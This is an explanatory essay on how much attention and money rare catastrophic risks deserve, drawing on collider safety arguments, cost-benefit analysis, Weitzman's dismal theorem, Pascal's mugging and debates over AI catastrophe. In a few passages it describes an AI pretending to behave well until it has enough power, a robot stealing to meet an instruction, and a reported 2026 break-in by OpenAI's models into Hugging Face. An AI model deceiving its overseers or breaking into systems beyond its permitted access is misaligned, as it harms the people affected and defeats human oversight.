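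The same dispute arose over the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the collider's main safety analysis of black holes, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. A number that small is almost useless to a reader, because the chance that some assumption behind it is wrong must be far larger.

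The written analysis was more persuasive because it relied on three arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes would evaporate immediately. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside Earth long ago and already damaged it. If both arguments failed, black holes that could consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted further study before the collider started. The collider began operating in 2008 without that study.

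One objection to their formula is that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that this is true of most estimates but not of one in a billion, because a probability that small can hardly fall any further. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the remaining 10% raises the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

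The choice of numbers is a more serious problem. The result in the example depends on assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nothing supports that figure. Before reading any report, a physicist might have thought that a new collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying Earth. Finding a mistake in the report would return her estimate to one in a billion, not to 1 in 1,000, and the formula would then give a total of about one in a billion. Many mistakes also don't change a report's conclusion, as was the case with the one at Brookhaven.

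Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, but they think anyone who uses a very low estimate should argue for it. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for the Large Hadron Collider's discoveries. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008 and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Most physicists would probably say it was far below that, but they would have to defend the claim with a general judgement about how nature works, because the detailed safety argument is assumed to have failed.

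The correction makes almost no difference to estimates of the risk from AI, which are rarely that small. A one-in-a-million adjustment raises 5% to 5.0001%. *Big bang, low bar* similarly argues that "Pascal's mugging" is not a problem for AI risk, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Pascal's mugging is the worry that a big enough threat could justify any demand, however improbable the threat. The argument works only if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, and they come largely from the sort of expert judgement that the surveys collected.

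## How much attention a rare, severe risk deserves

Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can still disagree about how much time and money it deserves. Saying that a risk gets too little attention means comparing that attention with some standard, and the available standards lead to very different conclusions.

One possible standard is how much people say the risk deserves. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 11%, while the median guess at current spending was 2%. Actual spending must be far lower, because 2% would be close to what the world spends on its armed forces. By this standard, the world neglects extinction even more than the respondents thought. But respondents gave up nothing by naming a high figure, and Americans in another of the project's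 samples ranked extinction below homelessness when they had to choose.

### What a cut in risk is worth

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. They begin with how much money people will give up to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 workers would accept $1,000 less pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

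Suppose a programme cuts the chance that everyone in the United States will die by 0.1 percentage points. With a population of 330 million, it saves 330,000 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $3.3 trillion. This estimate excludes people in other countries and people not yet born. The table shows how the benefit changes with the size of the risk and the share of it that the programme removes.

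| Chance that everyone dies | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 1% | 1% | 33,000 | $330 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3,300 | $33 billion |
| One in a million | 1% | 3.3 | $33 million |
| Any | None | 0 | Nothing |

The American judge Richard Posner applied this method to human extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004). He valued each life at only $50,000 and counted the 6 billion people then alive plus an arbitrary 6 billion future people, for a total loss of $600 trillion. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in a 2005 review of the book, points out that American regulators were using about $7 million per life, which would put the loss at $42 quadrillion for the people then alive alone.

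Posner based the $50,000 on the premise that people pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. He knew that economic theory did not support such a low figure, but used it to show that precautions could be worthwhile even at that value. Using it to decide how much attention a risk deserves would be circular, because if people neglect rare dangers, a value based on what they pay to avoid them will make that neglect look correct.

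Posner also worked backwards from a budget to the probability it implied. In a talk reported by Reason magazine, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing the budget by the cost gives an annual probability of one in 500,000. If the actual chance was higher, and more money could have removed the danger, the government was spending too little.

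But someone still has to judge the real probability. A columnist for The Harvard Crimson took Posner's analysis of particle accelerators to mean 600 expected deaths over a decade, which implies a one-in-10-million chance of a disaster that kills all 6 billion people. Harvard physicists told the columnist that the risk did not exist. With Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit of one in a trillion per year, the expected toll over the decade is at most 0.06 deaths.

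In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more detailed case for spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of one in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. Each American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

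They propose a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgement, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, it would save an expected 181,500 American lives, valued at $7 million each. Discounted at 7% a year, as if it all came at the end of the decade, the benefit is $646 billion. With what they consider more reasonable figures (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Most of it would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

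Whether the programme is worth its cost depends on how much it cuts the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a vast number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which is plausible but hard to check. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of 0.062 percentage points, and a cut of 0.01 points would return only about 16 cents per dollar.

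The cost of such a cut is very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. In the illustration above, a cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth $330 billion. If one year's spending were enough, the benefit could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the cost to 300 times the cost.

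About 94% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise are for protection against pandemics, including vaccine research and a network to look for new pathogens in waste water. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, or 3%. Their calculation is therefore better evidence that the United States underspends on pandemics than that it underspends on AI.

The method also works less well for large cuts in risk. It values a cut of 0.1 percentage points at $10,000 per person, which many Americans could pay over ten years. It values a cut of five percentage points at $500,000 per person, which is more than most could pay. Assessing catastrophes one at a time creates a related problem, according to an American Economic Association summary of work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, because each possible disaster changes how much it is worth paying to prevent the others. Ten programmes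 that each cost 15% of national income might all look worthwhile separately, but no country could afford them all.

Some philosophers would demand much more effort to prevent extinction because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Shulman and Thornley object that governments could then justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. They think governments should stick to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because voters would not accept such sacrifices.

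Another standard is to avoid ruin, meaning a loss from which recovery is impossible, without weighing it against ordinary gains. *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* supports this standard because small risks accumulate when people take them repeatedly. The standard is hard to apply because almost anything could conceivably lead to ruin. Wiener notes in his review that people can imagine more catastrophes when they are willing to consider lower probabilities, and that precautions against one catastrophe may cause another.

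### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cost-benefit analysis can break down for some catastrophes, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with uncertainty about how widely outcomes can vary. If scientists knew the spread exactly, outcomes might follow a bell curve, in which probability falls very fast toward the extremes. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely, and statisticians say the resulting distribution has a fat tail. The argument also relies on the idea that losing a dollar harms people more when they are poorer. In a formula that economists often use, this harm grows without limit as income approaches zero.

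Weitzman (2011) describes the expected loss from catastrophes as depending on a race between falling probabilities and rising damage. Suppose a loss of one unit of welfare has a 10% chance, so it adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and each larger loss is ten times the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely than the one before, the losses add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.112. If each is only five times less likely, they add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Any finite price for preventing the catastrophe then seems worth paying, so the analysis can't be used to decide how much to spend.

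Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The total expected loss stays finite if probabilities fall fast enough or if the harm has a limit. Bailey, in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*, recounts an example from Nordhaus in which the theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, though people spend far less on such dangers.

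People may be neglecting the risk, so what they spend doesn't show what they should spend. A better objection to paying $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance is that it means valuing the loss at $10^24. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $8 × 10^16, less than a ten-millionth of that.

Weitzman replied that a policymaker who thought his distribution and a milder one equally likely should still lean towards his, because averaging the two leaves a fat tail. He also wrote in 2011 that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem. Anthoff and Tol later tested the theorem on estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three standard climate-economic models did not support it, while the third did at low discount rates.

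Extinction is a finite loss if only people alive today count, so the theorem gives no reason to spend without limit on AI safety. But it still matters whether probability falls faster than damage grows, because an analyst who leaves out the least likely outcomes may leave out most of the expected loss.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Pascal's mugging raises a similar problem without any statistics. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a magical reward. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises 1,000 trillion extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal assigns a lower probability, the mugger can offset it by promising more days.

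In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He lets each person choose the threshold, and puts his own at about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon had suggested one in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men ignore.

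If people ignore every risk below some probability threshold, they could divide one serious danger into thousands of scenarios, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. Hayden Wilkinson raises a deeper problem in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). If an action is certain to save one life, it seems better to accept a slightly smaller chance, say 99% as large, of saving vastly more people. After about 2,750 such trades, the chance is one in a trillion. Approving of each trade seems to commit a person to preferring the final gamble to the certain rescue. To avoid that conclusion, they must say that at some point a 1% smaller chance outweighs any number of extra lives.

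Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but it hardly matters for a risk of several percent. A 5% chance is 500 times Buffon's threshold, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate is ten times the threshold. *Big bang, low bar* offers a more useful rule: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Pascal's mugging is relevant when someone multiplies a tiny change in risk by trillions of possible future lives. It may also seem relevant to a single citizen, who has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe alone.

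### When it is reasonable not to pay attention

Anthony Downs, who later described the issue-attention cycle, argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics because one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that the average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

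Suppose one candidate's AI policy would cut a voter's own risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to her at $10 million per life. If her vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, it is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her. Spending a weekend comparing the candidates' policies for that reason alone would waste her time. But if she values other Americans' lives as much as her own, the total benefit is $3.3 trillion and her vote is worth $55,000. Whether ignorance is rational therefore depends on how much voters care about other people and on whether studying the candidates would help them choose the better one.

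People seem to doubt their own influence. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, respondents gave governments an average of 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens only 3.0. This doubt may explain why few people read about AI risk. It is less useful for explaining why the voters in The Argument's poll who already expected extinction still ranked other issues higher. They had already formed a belief, and telling the pollster it was a priority would have taken little effort.

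Learning about a risk is also harder for some people than for others. A senator on a committee that oversees AI can affect policy far more than a voter can, so the same ignorance would be much harder to excuse in the senator.

### The case that AI catastrophe is too speculative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Asteroid 2024 YR4 posed a speculative risk because it was either on course to hit Earth or not, and astronomers could find out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as a speculative risk, since further observation is unlikely to settle whether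 it will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe by following its instructions too literally, because organisations give a system important work only after it has performed well on less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would soon stop using it. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

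Some critics reject cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a precise model, so their numbers are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policy are just as uncertain. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

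A speculative risk can still be serious. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the overall probability is 5%. Astronomers studied the asteroid in Narayanan and Kapoor's own example intensely because its danger was uncertain. A government that declines to estimate a risk's probability still has to decide how much to spend on it, and dividing that amount by the loss the catastrophe would cause, as Posner does, shows what probability would justify the spending.

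Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual testing is stronger, but it assumes that tests reveal dangerous behaviour before it can do great harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was evidence that AI can cause damage its developers did not intend. The break-in was also the sort of smaller failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to come first and prompt repairs. It cannot show whether a much more capable system would also have a smaller failure before doing great harm.

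Other critics dispute the essay's broader picture of AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning its goals with their own. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. *Radical Optionality* objects to waiting for better evidence, because governments may need years to build the expertise and institutions to act on it.

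Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, and they favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they oppose measures that restrict people on the basis of anticipated harm, burden companies for what others may do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that governments can try to control. AI has no such bottleneck, and they say publicly available models are only months behind the best ones.

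Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation. On pandemics, however, their views are close to Shulman and Thornley's. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better detection of new diseases would help whether or not AI contributed to an outbreak. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is therefore about restrictions on AI companies and does not affect most of Shulman and Thornley's budget.

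Attention to a speculative danger may lead politicians to choose bad policies. The experiments on crowding out did not find that extinction headlines made readers dismiss AI's present harms, but they did not cover legislation. If the danger of bad policy is real, the sensible response is to compare the policies, which takes more attention from officials.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Cost-benefit analysis can show that a country should spend more on a rare danger even when nobody there is making a mistake. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives one reason why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from taking more while everyone shares the harm. When fishermen deplete a lake, catches shrink, prices rise and communities can learn to set limits. A rare catastrophe may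 give no such warning, and the first one may leave nobody to learn from it. Wiener considers this inability to learn a better argument for precaution than uncertainty.

He attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes partly to psychology, since people cannot recall examples and large numbers of deaths numb them. He also blames underdeterrence, the failure of legal penalties to discourage a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend no more than $10 billion to remove a danger that costs society a hundred times as much. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because no court would be left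 to collect.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. This does not fit very well with the opinions people give about AI when asked. In Germany, experts judged AI scenarios less risky than the public did. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, 5%, is also close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of extinction-risk experts. Wiener's prediction fits better if worry means making the danger a priority.

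Countries face a problem like that of Wiener's fishermen. Schubert and colleagues cite the argument that reducing catastrophic risk is a public good. Because it protects people whether or not they have paid, the argument goes, each has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that would cut global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so a government that counted only American lives would reject it. If other countries together valued it at the same amount, the total benefit would be almost $1.3 trillion, and all the countries could gain by sharing the cost.

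Competition between AI developers can have a similar result. Shulman and Thornley warn that the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. If ten companies independently judge whether an unsafe system is safe enough to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

Elections also discourage politicians from reducing rare risks. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 1.85% per decade, it is about 0.7% in a four-year presidential term. A president who removed the danger completely would face the expense immediately, but voters would see no difference more than 99% of the time. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about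 $15 in later damage. Voters may undervalue prevention or be unable to tell which politicians provided it.

Even a government that wants to prepare may struggle to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that decades of extra procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the American government bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier, because a president can order it alone.

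### Individual error and institutional failure

A person makes an error when her priorities conflict with her own beliefs and values. Coleman and colleagues found signs of this error in people who would make preventing extinction society's top priority only if its probability were very high, although these people may have cared about things other than the number of deaths. An institution fails when it does not provide protection that citizens would pay for if they could act together. Teaching people about probability might correct personal errors, but it would not fix institutional failures such as a company's liability being limited to what it owns.

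American AI policy may suffer from the second problem without much of the first. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI, but few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters. If voters reasonably choose candidates for their views on health care, legislators who want to keep their seats have good reason to focus on health care too, and Congress may neglect an AI measure that most voters want.

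Public inattention to a severe risk can be harmless. Most people seldom think about asteroids, and they don't need to, because NASA has paid astronomers to find the large ones. The public could leave the risks of AI to specialists in the same way if those specialists were independent of the AI companies and had access to their most capable systems.
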